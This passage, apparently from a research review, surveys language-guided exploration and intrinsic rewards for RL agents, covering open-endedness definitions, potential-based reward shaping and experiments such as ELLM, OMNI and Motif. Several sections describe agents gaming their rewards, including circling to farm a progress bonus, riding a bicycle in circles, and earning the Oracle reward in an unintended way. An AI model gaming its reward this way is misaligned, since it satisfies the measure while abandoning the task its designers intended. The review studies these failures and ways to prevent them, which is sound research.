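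- It is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- It is learnable if ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the series always makes artifact T easier to predict.

A screen of random static fails the test for novelty, because the observer soon predicts it as well as anyone can. If the screen keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static, it isn't learnable, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a stream of new aircraft designs, which would be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering. A mouse might find the designs novel but could learn nothing from them, and a vastly knowledgeable alien might find nothing new in them.

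By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for human players, who could not predict its new strategies but could learn from them, though only within Go, a game people invented. AdA, an agent trained on up to 25 billion task variants in a simulated world, was open-ended for about a month of training, after which the novelty leveled off.

The definition counts whichever features the observer chooses to predict as the interesting ones, and has no separate term for interestingness. Language could help identify what is interesting. Hughes and colleagues argue that large models trained on human data have learned human notions of interestingness, so they could suggest variations and select among them.

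Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising that amount in proportion to time. A set of eight slot machines is not open-ended, because three bits are enough to identify the best one. Their example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches with unknown effects. About one in six is worth turning on, so there is always another to find. The objection is fair, but their definition depends on a reward, which an open-ended search may not have.

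*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an older approach that needs no task reward. It equates interestingness with the rate at which data become more compressible. The agent stores everything it observes and looks for regularities that let it store the same history in fewer bits. Its intrinsic reward is the number of bits saved. If a rule about how things fall cuts a record of falling objects from 8,000 bits to 5,000, the agent's reward is 3,000. A dark room and static are both boring, because the room's description is already about as short as it can get and the static's never gets shorter.

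However, the agent finds out how much it can save only after doing the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past savings predict future ones. They prove that, under two standard assumptions about which data are likely, the expected further saving falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. They measure this time by how many bits of complexity the explanations have gained without saving anything, and each additional bit roughly halves the expected saving. The size of earlier breakthroughs hardly matters, although many practical systems rely on it.

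Under a third assumption, which favours data that a computer can generate quickly, the theory predicts almost no further progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, about 2.3 billion in the largest, and found that recent progress did predict more progress. The programs were tiny, so it is uncertain how well this rule applies to an agent exploring a game. If it does, the agent should focus on the areas where it made progress most recently.

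### A bonus that an agent cannot farm

Any reward for novelty, interest or progress carries the risk that the agent will pursue it at the expense of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an added reward leaves the best policies unchanged if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters. The potential, Φ, gives each state a number, for example an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, so later rewards count for less. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

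The proof is a matter of adding up. Over a run that starts in s₀, the discounted bonuses are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all the potential terms cancel except −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return shifts by that same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

A loop of three states shows the difference from an ordinary bonus. An agent walks from a hall, A, through a passage, B, to a door, C. There it can go through the door, which earns a task reward of 10 and ends the run, or walk back to A. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a language model adds a reward of 3 whenever a caption describes the agent moving closer to the door. The steps from A to B and from B to C each earn 3, and the walk back earns nothing. Going straight through the door is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81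 × 10 = 13.8. One lap is worth 5.7, and circling forever is worth 5.7/(1 − 0.729), or about 21, so the agent does best by circling and never going through the door.

If the same judgements are used as potentials, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(C) = 6, the three steps of a lap earn 2.7, 2.4 and −6. With discounting, each lap totals 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it.

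| Policy | Task reward alone | With 3 for each report of progress | With the potential-based bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go through the door | 8.1 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |

The last column requires the state that ends the run to have a potential of 0, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states. The potentials may change during training, so a designer can keep improving them.

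Agents do exploit such loops. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point.

A caption bonus that shrinks with repetition limits this kind of farming, but a fixed bonus for reaching a suggested goal or getting a good verdict does not. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents bonuses from accumulating this way, though it can still change which course of action looks best.

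Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply the theorem to language models in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. A model scores the agent's progress between 0 and 1, and a multiple of the score serves as the potential. Because the theorem holds for any potential, the scores can be wrong in every state without changing the best policy. They checked this on a three-state problem with four sets of potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward, and the best policy was the same each time. Some protection of this kind seems necessary, because when they asked a language model for plans for 20 grid-world tasks, the plans covered on average only 55% of the subgoals that a person had listed.

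Despite this guarantee, a bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a potential-based bonus has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good its options are, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit depends on what those estimates were before the change. Shaping also preserves any flaw in the task reward, so if pushing boxes onto the floor earns the full reward, it is still a best policy after shaping. In an open-ended search with no task reward, every policy earns the same total, −Φ(s₀), so the bonus gives the agent no lasting reason to prefer one policy over another.

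The original theorem does not cover novelty bonuses, because they depend on what the agent has already seen. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the theorem to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, such as the number of different states visited so far. They prove that if such a potential never decreases and has an upper limit, no agent can settle on a policy that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the task. The number of different captions an agent has seen satisfies both conditions if the set of possible captions is finite.

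### When maximising an intrinsic reward means learning less

A bonus that an agent can't farm can still be a poor guide to what the agent should find out. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) study this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* with an imaginary machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting it reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then the display stays off. Playing with it keeps a display of random digits and colours running. The agent will notice the alarm if it rings, whichever option it chooses. It already knows the rule behind the display, so watching the display teaches it nothing.

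Inspection is the better choice because it gives the agent strictly more information than playing does. Once the agent knows the rule, it can simulate everything it would have seen on the display. If it plays instead and the alarm has not rung, it cannot tell whether the alarm is late or will never ring, no matter how long it has waited.

Viteri and colleagues worked out what an agent would choose if it maximised each intrinsic reward perfectly. With a count bonus, it plays if the count runs over at least 64 steps. It also plays when rewarded for surprising observations or for being able to influence what it sees, since its buttons affect the digits. When rewarded for information gain, meaning the reduction in its uncertainty about how the machine will behave, it inspects.

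Some rewards for changing one's beliefs also fail. In another example, one option reveals the results of four coin tosses at once, while the other reveals three of them one by one and never the fourth. The information gain is four bits for the first option and three for the second. But suppose the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities that the agent gives to the 16 possible outcomes. Learning all four results at once then earns 1.875, while learning three one by one earns 1 each, for a total of 3, so the agent prefers the option that reveals less.

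The paper proves that total information gain always favours better exploration if the agent considers a finite number of possible worlds and gives each a nonzero probability. The guarantee fails for the alarm because it has infinitely many possible delays. Inspecting and playing both earn two bits over unlimited time. These results concern perfect maximisers in very small environments, and the paper does not deal with language.

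It does suggest when captions would help. As with the flowers in Pokémon Red, an unchanging caption such as "random digits" would stop a count bonus from drawing the agent to the display, but a person or model can write that caption only with prior knowledge that the digits are uninformative.

### Does language tie a search to the familiar?

The main objection to guiding a search with language comes from this reliance on existing knowledge. A language model learns from what people have written, so when it judges what is worth trying, it largely predicts what people would think. Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise this objection to OMNI, a system in which a language model picks out interesting tasks. In their view, OMNI in effect picks what a human would want to learn next. A machine with different knowledge might learn more from something else, and they doubt that a language model can tell promising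 directions from dead ends in unexplored areas.

The argument for stepping stones strengthens the objection. If the way to an unforeseen result leads through states that look unpromising, a sensible adviser will advise against them. If a discovery needed two consecutive moves, each as unlikely as Move 37, an agent that chose each move as often as humans do would make the discovery about once in 100 million tries.

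The usual reply is that familiar steps can combine to produce an unfamiliar result, as FunSearch illustrates. If a language model offers 20 sensible options at each of ten steps, there are 20¹⁰ possible plans, or about ten trillion, and people can have tried only a tiny fraction of them.

This reply is more convincing when the language model only proposes steps than when it also decides what to keep. An evaluator scores whatever the model proposes, so a strange combination survives at least until then. A model that also chooses which half-finished results deserve more effort may discard the strange ones before they lead anywhere. A caption can cause the same loss if it describes something new as something familiar.

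An experiment could decide between the two views. Researchers would need a problem whose best known solution appeared after the language model's training data ended. They would first record the probability the model assigns to each step of that solution and the ratings it gives the intermediate results. Then they would run many searches with the model's guidance and many without it, using the same evaluator and budget.

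If the objection is right, unguided searches will sometimes find good solutions containing steps that the model rated as very unlikely, and guided searches will keep missing those solutions even with a much larger budget. If the reply is right, guided searches will find equally good solutions made of steps that the model rated as likely, and experts shown those steps in advance would not have foreseen the result. If guided searches only found what the experts expected, but sooner, they would be useful but would not settle the dispute. FunSearch's results can't settle it either, because nobody knows whether its language model's biases kept it from finding larger cap sets.

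## Experiments in which language measures novelty or sets goals

Most experiments so far have compared an agent that explores without language to the same agent with language added, measuring how quickly each reaches goals that people listed in advance. This can show that language speeds up a search, but not that it leads to results experts would not have foreseen, because a solution that isn't on the list adds nothing to the score.

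### Novelty counted in words

Mu and colleagues tested their idea of a caption-based novelty bonus by adding language to two existing methods. One of them, NovelD, rewards an agent for stepping from a familiar state into a less familiar one:

bonus = max(N(new state) − α × N(old state), 0).

N is the novelty of a state and α is a weight. If α is 0.5, an agent that steps from a state with novelty 0.2 to one with novelty 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, and it earns nothing for stepping back. The agent can earn the bonus for a given state only once per episode (one attempt at the task).

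NovelD estimates novelty with random network distillation. A fixed network with random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions improve for states the agent visits often, so a large error suggests that the agent has rarely visited a state. The language version, L-NovelD, adds a bonus computed in the same way from captions. It keeps the original bonus because captions can be rare and the agent needs a reason to explore between them. Agents with only the caption bonus did worse.

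The other method, AMIGo, trains a teacher network that sets goals and a student network that earns a reward for reaching them. The teacher earns a reward when the student takes more than a threshold number of steps to reach a goal, and a penalty when the student reaches it sooner or not at all. The threshold rises by one step whenever the student completes ten goals in a row, so the goals get harder. The original method uses squares on the map as goals, while L-AMIGo uses captions that have already appeared during training, such as "go to the red door". L-AMIGo's teacher also learns to predict which captions the student can achieve from its starting position.

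Mu and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks with sparse rewards. Six were grid puzzles in which the agent must get a ball out of a locked room. The other seven came from MiniHack, a set of small challenges based on the game NetHack. In one, the agent must find a wand, pick it up, choose to zap something, select the wand and aim it at a minotaur. The grid puzzles have 652 possible messages, of which each task needs only 6 to 12. MiniHack also produces messages such as "That is a silly thing to zap".

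Averaged over all tasks, L-AMIGo scored 0.27 more than AMIGo, a gain of 47%, and L-NovelD scored 0.35 more than NovelD, a gain of 85%. The gains were generally larger in larger environments, where the number of states grows but the number of messages hardly does. AMIGo beat L-AMIGo on a medium version of the wand task but learned nothing on the hard version. An agent that earned a fixed reward for every message also failed, so the messages helped only when combined with a measure of novelty or difficulty.

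Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, had dealt with unhelpful messages in another way. Their agent receives an instruction, such as "put the red ball next to the blue box", and learns which simpler instructions, such as "go to the red ball", its successful runs have in common. It earns a bonus for completing each of these at most once per episode, so it can't collect more by repeating them. When it completes the whole task, the program subtracts the bonuses. This method requires an instruction to start from, which Mu and colleagues' agents did not have.

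### Was it the meaning of the words?

In Mu and colleagues' MiniHack experiments, all agents received the game's messages as input, including those without a language bonus. The advantage of the language bonus therefore came from using the messages as targets for exploration, rather than from the extra information about its surroundings that captions can give an agent.

Mu and colleagues also replaced every message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. The same states still shared a label, but the labels no longer showed that the two goals were alike. L-NovelD did about as well as before, while L-AMIGo's score fell by 0.20. Mu and colleagues conclude that language helps in these tasks mainly by grouping states.

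That fits L-NovelD, but 0.20 is about three quarters of L-AMIGo's advantage over AMIGo, so for that method the wording seems to have mattered more than the grouping. This is probably because L-AMIGo's student has to carry out its goals. If it can already go to the yellow door, the shared words help it learn to go to the red one.

Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, studied exploration in 3D environments, where an agent that walks around a table changes nearly every pixel it sees without finding anything new. They modified random network distillation and Never Give Up, which rewards an agent for reaching states unlike those it stored earlier in the episode. The modified methods compare states by their captions, or by the output of an image network trained to match pictures with captions. The second option needs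 no captions during exploration. With either option, only the exploration bonus uses this information, not the policy.

Tam and colleagues trained a network to predict the caption of each view and rewarded the agent when the prediction was poor. To test whether the captions' meaning mattered, they repeated the experiment with captions scrambled by a fixed random rule. Views that looked alike still got the same caption, and each caption remained about as common as before. Agents with scrambled captions learned to lift objects faster than agents with a bonus based on pixels, but they failed at the harder tasks of putting an object in a particular place and finding one in a house. Agents with the true captions did better, so grouping views into coarse categories was not enough on its own.

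The results of the two controls are compatible. Replacing messages with numbers keeps the same states grouped together, and a novelty bonus works almost as well. Scrambling the captions changes which states are grouped together, and the bonus stops working on difficult tasks. A novelty bonus therefore seems to need the categories that language provides more than the words themselves, while an agent that pursues goals also benefits from similarities between words.

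Tam and colleagues' versions of Never Give Up, with real captions or the image network, improved sample efficiency (how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience) by 50–70% on lifting and placing and by 18–38% on finding. When the image network was trained only to name single objects, the method improved performance on lifting and placing but worsened it on finding. In a simulated city with no task reward, agents with captions covered up to three times as much ground as agents without them, and agents with the image network covered twice as much. The captions mostly named whatever the agent was looking at and did not identify its location.

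Neither team tried to measure unforeseen solutions. Mu and colleagues measured reward on set tasks, and Tam and colleagues measured performance on set tasks and the number of squares visited on a map. L-AMIGo's goals are readable, so they offer glimpses of what else the agents might have tried. On the wand task, its teacher for a while proposed throwing stones at the minotaur, a reasonable idea that doesn't work in the game.

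### Goals made from known phrases

L-AMIGo's teacher can propose only captions that have already appeared. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces IMAGINE, an agent that makes up new goals. The agent controls a hand in a simple 2D world with three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cacti and sofas. It can move, grasp objects, and make animals or plants grow by bringing them supplies.

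At first the agent knows no language and has no goals. After each episode, a program acting as a parent describes what the agent achieved, such as "grasp red lion". The agent stores these descriptions as possible goals and trains a network to recognise when a description is true. That network supplies the agent's reward, so the agent can practise without feedback from the parent.

To invent a goal, the agent looks for descriptions that differ by one word. If it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", even if nobody has described a growing tree to it. The method is crude, and fewer than half of the resulting goals are achievable.

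Colas and colleagues tested this on plants. The parent described growing animals but never growing plants. Animals in this world grow if they receive either food or water, while plants need only water. Before the agent started to invent goals, it brought plants food and water equally often, as it would for an animal. Once it made growing plants a goal, its own reward network rewarded it only for bringing water, and it gradually switched to water.

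Across all goals the parent never mentioned, the agent succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for an agent that didn't invent goals. Using random strings of known words as goals brought no significant improvement, so the benefit did not come merely from having more goals. The benefit also depended on how the policy was built. The successful policy processed each object separately with the same network, so a skill learned on one object could transfer to another. A policy that processed the whole scene at once succeeded only about 15% of the time, with or without invented goals.

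The agent discovered how to grow a plant, but the researchers already knew how, since they had written the rule about water and deliberately left it out of the agent's lessons. The experiment comes closer to testing for unforeseen solutions than the previous two because it measures success on goals outside the agent's experience. The agent also tried to grow furniture by bringing it supplies. This achieves nothing in this world, but in a richer one the same habit could reveal effects that the designers had not planned, though it would also waste a lot of time.

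### Asking a language model for goals

IMAGINE has no way to tell that growing a lamp is a less promising idea than growing a tree. ELLM, the method that Du and colleagues introduced, takes that knowledge from a language model. At each step:

1. A program writes a caption of what the agent sees and carries.
2. A language model receives the caption, a list of verbs the agent can use, and the question "What do you do?" It returns a list of goals.
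3. The program removes any goal that the agent has already reached in this episode.
4. The agent acts, and the program writes a caption of what it just did.
5. A smaller network turns this caption and each goal into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. If the closest match is above a threshold, the agent earns a reward equal to the similarity.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b it is

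similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but with two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical directions give 1, and directions at right angles give 0.

Suppose the agent stands between a tree and a cow, the similarity threshold is 0.8, and the language model suggests "chop tree", "attack cow" and "drink water". The agent cuts down the tree, and the caption is "you cut down a tree". If the caption's similarities to the three goals are 0.86, 0.31 and 0.22, the agent receives a reward of 0.86. When it cuts down another tree in the same episode, the first goal is no longer on the list. The best remaining match is 0.31, which is below the threshold, so the agent receives no reward.

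A lower threshold allows for more varied wording but can reward the agent for goals it hasn't reached. For example, if the agent cuts some grass and the caption has a similarity of 0.6 to "chop tree", a threshold of 0.5 would reward it for chopping a tree. Du and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5 when they replaced their rule-based captions with a network trained partly on descriptions by people, because people word things differently. The agent then earned many rewards for the wrong achievements, especially when the descriptions shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". Performance dropped but remained fairly good.

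The main tests took place in Crafter, a simplified 2D version of the game Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and fend off monsters. Du and colleagues made exploration harder by replacing an all-purpose "do" action with separate pairs of verbs and nouns. This raised the number of actions from 17 to 260, most of them pointless, such as drinking a furnace. They sorted the language model's suggestions, and the goals for which the agent earned a reward, as follows:

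| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible and achievable | Chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation | Mine stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | Attack plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

Bad suggestions were often harmless, because an agent can't earn a reward for something it can't do. But about a third of the rewarded goals defied common sense. The program counted such a goal as reached if the agent merely tried the action in front of the right object.

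ELLM's agents still reached about 6 of the game's achievements per episode without any reward from the game. Agents that received only sensible goals suited to the situation, from a list written by people, reached about 9, and agents with several kinds of novelty bonus reached fewer than 3. One of these bonuses rewarded any verb-noun pair the agent had not yet tried in that episode, including "drink tree". This bonus also used words and rewarded each pair only once per episode, so its agents' low score is good evidence that ELLM's advantage came from the language model's choice of goals. ELLM also needed the rule against repeated rewards, because without it the agents just repeated a few easy goals.

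Du and colleagues then used the trained agents to help new agents learn seven specific tasks, such as making a wooden sword. The trained agent chose half of the exploratory actions that each new agent would otherwise have taken at random. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, though results varied a lot between tasks and runs.

Two details weaken the Crafter result as evidence of the language model's knowledge. The examples in the prompt already contained 6 of the 10 sensible actions for which the agent earned rewards. When Du and colleagues cut the examples to two goals, the agents reached as many achievements as before, although only 34.1% of suggestions were now sensible and achievable. But they also told the model in the new prompt to use its knowledge of Minecraft. People have written a great deal about Minecraft, so the method might do worse in a game with unfamiliar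 rules.

The language model also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. In Crafter, an agent needs one to mine stone, which in turn leads to better tools, so the omission closed off a large part of the game. The objection that a language model keeps a search away from unfamiliar stepping stones can therefore apply to familiar ones too, because the model may fail to suggest them. Du and colleagues suggest combining ELLM with a novelty bonus to give the agent some reason to try things the model leaves out.

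ELLM was also tested in Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot tidies a room by putting five misplaced objects where they belong. For each object and place, the language model answered yes or no to whether the object should go there. It rejected 88–94% of the wrong places but recognised only 50–88% of the right ones. During training without a task reward, ELLM's agents put more objects in the right place than the other agents in three of the four rooms. Their advantage was largest in the two rooms where the model's answers were most accurate.

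Housekeep's correct placements came from a survey of where people think objects belong. The language model suggested putting a vase on the living-room table, which Du and colleagues call reasonable but which is a mistake according to the survey. An arrangement better than the surveyed one would therefore lower the score. The Crafter test is less strict, since an agent can do other things along the way, but it also counts only achievements that the game's designer defined.

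### Learnable and interesting

ELLM's language model receives information about the agent's surroundings but not about how well the agent has learned each skill. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) chooses the agent's next task by combining a language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting with a record of the agent's progress. The agent receives one task at a time and a reward for completing it.

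Learning progress is the difference between an agent's recent success rate on a task and a slower-moving average of that rate. If the recent rate is 40% and the slower average is 25%, the progress is 15 percentage points, before an adjustment that gives more weight to hard tasks. A task that the agent always completes or always fails shows no progress, so the agent rarely trains on it. A falling success rate also counts as progress, because it means the agent is forgetting how to do the task.

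This still leaves tasks that are learnable but pointless. An agent that can collect one piece of wood can make progress on collecting two, then three. OMNI therefore gives a language model a list of what the agent already does well and asks which other tasks are interesting. OMNI then multiplies the chance of choosing each task the model labels boring by 0.001.

In their Crafter test, Zhang and colleagues treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and added 90 boring tasks, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If all 105 learnable tasks showed equal progress, an agent that followed learning progress alone would spend 15/105, or 14%, of its training on interesting tasks. Giving the boring tasks less weight would raise that share to 15/15.09, or more than 99%.

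They ran a similar test in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each made up of one to five instructions. The table gives the median number of tasks that agents learned to complete at least 20% of the time:

| How the next task is chosen | Crafter, 105 learnable tasks | Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | BabyAI, 1,364 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
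| By learning progress and interestingness (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 |

In BabyAI, choosing tasks by learning progress instead of at random helped agents learn three more tasks, and adding the language model helped them learn another four. In Crafter, most of the improvement came from learning progress, and the language model added a smaller but clear gain. OMNI's agents even learned more of the boring tasks in Crafter, about 68 compared with 46, although they seldom practised them. They probably learned these tasks because making advanced tools requires collecting the same materials many times.

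In Crafter, the researchers decided beforehand which tasks were interesting and made the boring ones by adding numbers to the interesting ones. OMNI did almost as well as a version that used the researchers' own choices. This shows that a language model can recognise repetition that people find dull and that skipping it speeds up learning, but not that the model can recognise a promising task that people would have overlooked. OMNI also did well when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or the same tasks in different words, but the researchers had again decided in advance which tasks were interesting.

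Zhang and colleagues also tried OMNI without a fixed list of tasks. In a simulated kitchen, the language model GPT-4 proposed new tasks during training and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could locate an apple, a knife and a potato, but could not yet pick anything up. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

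OMNI's agents learned more tasks than agents that practised randomly generated ones. Part of this advantage came from OMNI's tasks being easier, since a random task could require meeting up to ten conditions in a row and most were too hard. This is the most open-ended of the tests so far because nobody had listed the tasks in advance. Zhang and colleagues counted how many tasks the agents completed, but did not measure whether any task or solution would have surprised a person.

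OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 successor to OMNI, uses a language model to write the code for new environments as well as the tasks in them. This gives it more scope to produce unforeseen results, but also makes success harder to measure. If the same language model generates the tasks and selects the interesting ones, a growing count of solved tasks could reflect only that model's criteria for what is interesting. Judges who had not worked on the system would have to decide which results were new and valuable.

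MAGELLAN, from 2025, addresses the other half of OMNI's method, measuring learning progress. Testing the agent on every task becomes impractical when there are very many tasks. MAGELLAN's agent is a language model that learns to predict its own progress, so practice on one goal also updates its estimates for goals with a similar meaning. This helps it choose among many goals, but it still chooses them based on how fast it is learning, not on whether the results are worth having.

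### Children, adults and agents in the same game

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., PNAS, November 2026) compared agents with people in Crafter. Twenty-six children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes, with no assigned goal and no score shown. The agents, none of which used language, trained for a million steps, some with a bonus for novelty and some with a bonus for reaching a wide spread of states.

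Adults explored furthest, although they took only about 2,700 actions each. The agents trained with NovelD did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map. Unlike the agents, people already had everyday knowledge, for example that axes cut wood. ELLM takes this kind of knowledge from a language model, but the study was not designed to measure how much of the gap such knowledge explains.

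Lidayan and colleagues also found that both children and adults who reached more achievements had visited a wider variety of states and had higher empowerment, a measure of how much a player's actions determine what happens next. If four actions reliably lead to four different outcomes, empowerment is two bits, and if they all lead to the same outcome, it is zero. The variety of states rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. They suggest that novelty may be a better guide early in exploration and empowerment a better one later. They did not train an agent to seek empowerment because calculating it at that scale required too much computation.

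The finding most relevant to language is that children who devoted a larger share of their self-talk to goals also reached more achievements per episode. The researchers transcribed remarks such as "I need to mine some stuff" and used a language model to pick out those that expressed a goal. The correlation was 0.80 among the ten children who made at least five remarks. They found no such link for questions or for adults.

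Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had reported the same correlation in a preprint with nearly the same title, so the finding survived into the published version. A related one did not. In the preprint, children who spoke more words per minute had significantly higher empowerment, while the published paper reports no significant link between children's rate of speech and any measure. (Its introduction still mentions a significant correlation between how much children talked and how well they did, which its own results contradict.)

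With only ten children, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.95, by a standard formula. The reported p-value of 0.005 is also not corrected for multiple comparisons. The researchers looked at two kinds of remark, five exploration scores and two age groups, which makes 20 comparisons, and a strict correction would raise the p-value to 0.1, which is not significant. They call the analysis exploratory, and they add in the published version that the cause could run the other way, since children who are keener to explore may also talk more about what they want to do.

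Researchers can separate the effect of giving an agent a goal in words from the effect of rewarding it for reaching that goal. Du and colleagues did this with ELLM, which rewards agents for following a language model's suggestions. Some agents also received the suggestions as input, while others received only the rewards. During initial training in Crafter, the agents that received the suggestions explored no better than the others. In that experiment, language helped by determining what the agents were rewarded for, and they did not need to receive the suggestions themselves.

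## Experiments in which a language model judges behaviour or writes the reward

A language model can also guide an agent without setting it a goal, by judging what the agent has done or by writing the program that calculates its reward. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses the first method because evaluating a result is often easier than producing one. Its language model never picks an action, so it doesn't need to know how the agent's controls work.

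Motif was tested on NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. The dungeon is different in every game. About 10–20% of the game's screens include a short message, such as "The door opens", and Motif uses these messages as captions.

### From preferences to a reward

Motif has three stages:

1. The language model Llama 2 reads pairs of messages from a large collection of recorded games. For each pair, it summarises what it knows about NetHack, discusses the two messages, and picks the better one or neither.
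2. A smaller network, the reward model, learns to give each message a score that fits these preferences.
3. An agent learns to play NetHack with the scores as its intrinsic reward, either alone or added to the task reward.

Llama 2 works only in the first stage, so the agent can then play for billions of steps without it. In the second stage, the scores r(a) and r(b) of two messages determine how likely the language model is to prefer message a:

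P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If the scores are 2 and 0, this probability is 7.39/(7.39 + 1), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the language model's choices as probable as possible. When the language model picked neither message, training pulls their scores together. Only the difference between scores matters (12 and 10 would also give 0.88), so Motif rescales the scores before the agent uses them.

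The agent's reward for a message is

intrinsic reward = score / N^β if the score is at least ε, and 0 otherwise.

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and β controls how fast the reward shrinks. Suppose β is 1, the threshold ε is 0.5, and "The door opens" has a score of 0.9. The agent earns 0.9 for the first door, 0.45 for the second and 0.09 for the tenth. If it opened and closed the same door a hundred times, it would earn about 4.7, compared with 90 without the division. A message with a score of 0.4 earns nothing because the threshold excludes weak preferences, which are more likely to be mistakes. With a threshold above zero, bad events also earn nothing rather than a direct penalty.

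### Better scores without the score

Agents trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both did better still.

The reason seems to be that the score is a somewhat deceptive reward. An agent can raise it early by hurrying down the dungeon and picking up gold, but it then arrives too weak to fight the stronger monsters on deeper levels. Agents trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and survived longer. Agents trained on both rewards used these skills to go deeper, where they collected more gold and points but died sooner. Klissarov and colleagues also point out that Motif rewards events, such as a door opening, that usually lead to discoveries, so the agent gets feedback before the discovery.

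However, Motif's reward was less independent of the score than this comparison suggests. The recorded games came from agents trained on the score for up to a billion steps each. The standard prompt also included hints that a higher score, kills, gold and deeper levels were good. When Klissarov and colleagues removed these hints, agents trained only on Motif's reward still played well, but their scores were clearly lower.

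The Motif experiments also included tasks with a single reward for reaching the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. On the two harder tasks, agents with only the task reward never succeeded, even when given an added novelty bonus from random network distillation. Agents with Motif's reward made clear progress, even without the task reward. On the easiest task, Motif's agents learned faster, but agents with the novelty bonus eventually succeeded more often. Motif's agents also earned the reward for finding a character called the Oracle, though in a way nobody intended.

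### Changing the judge and its instructions

Klissarov and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as judges of the messages. Agents reached the third level more often when a larger version had done the judging. A year later, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of the newer Llama 3.1 on other NetHack tasks. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different. Perhaps a judge only needs to be good enough to sort the messages, and newer small models already are.

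Designers can also change an agent's style of play by adding a sentence to the prompt. The table compares three such agents with an agent whose judge received no hints:

| Added instruction | Measure | Change (plausible range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer agents that maximise their gold | Gold collected | +106% (64% to 157%) |
| Prefer agents that go down the dungeon | Levels descended | +17% (9% to 26%) |
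| Prefer agents that engage in combat | Monsters killed | +150% (140% to 161%) |

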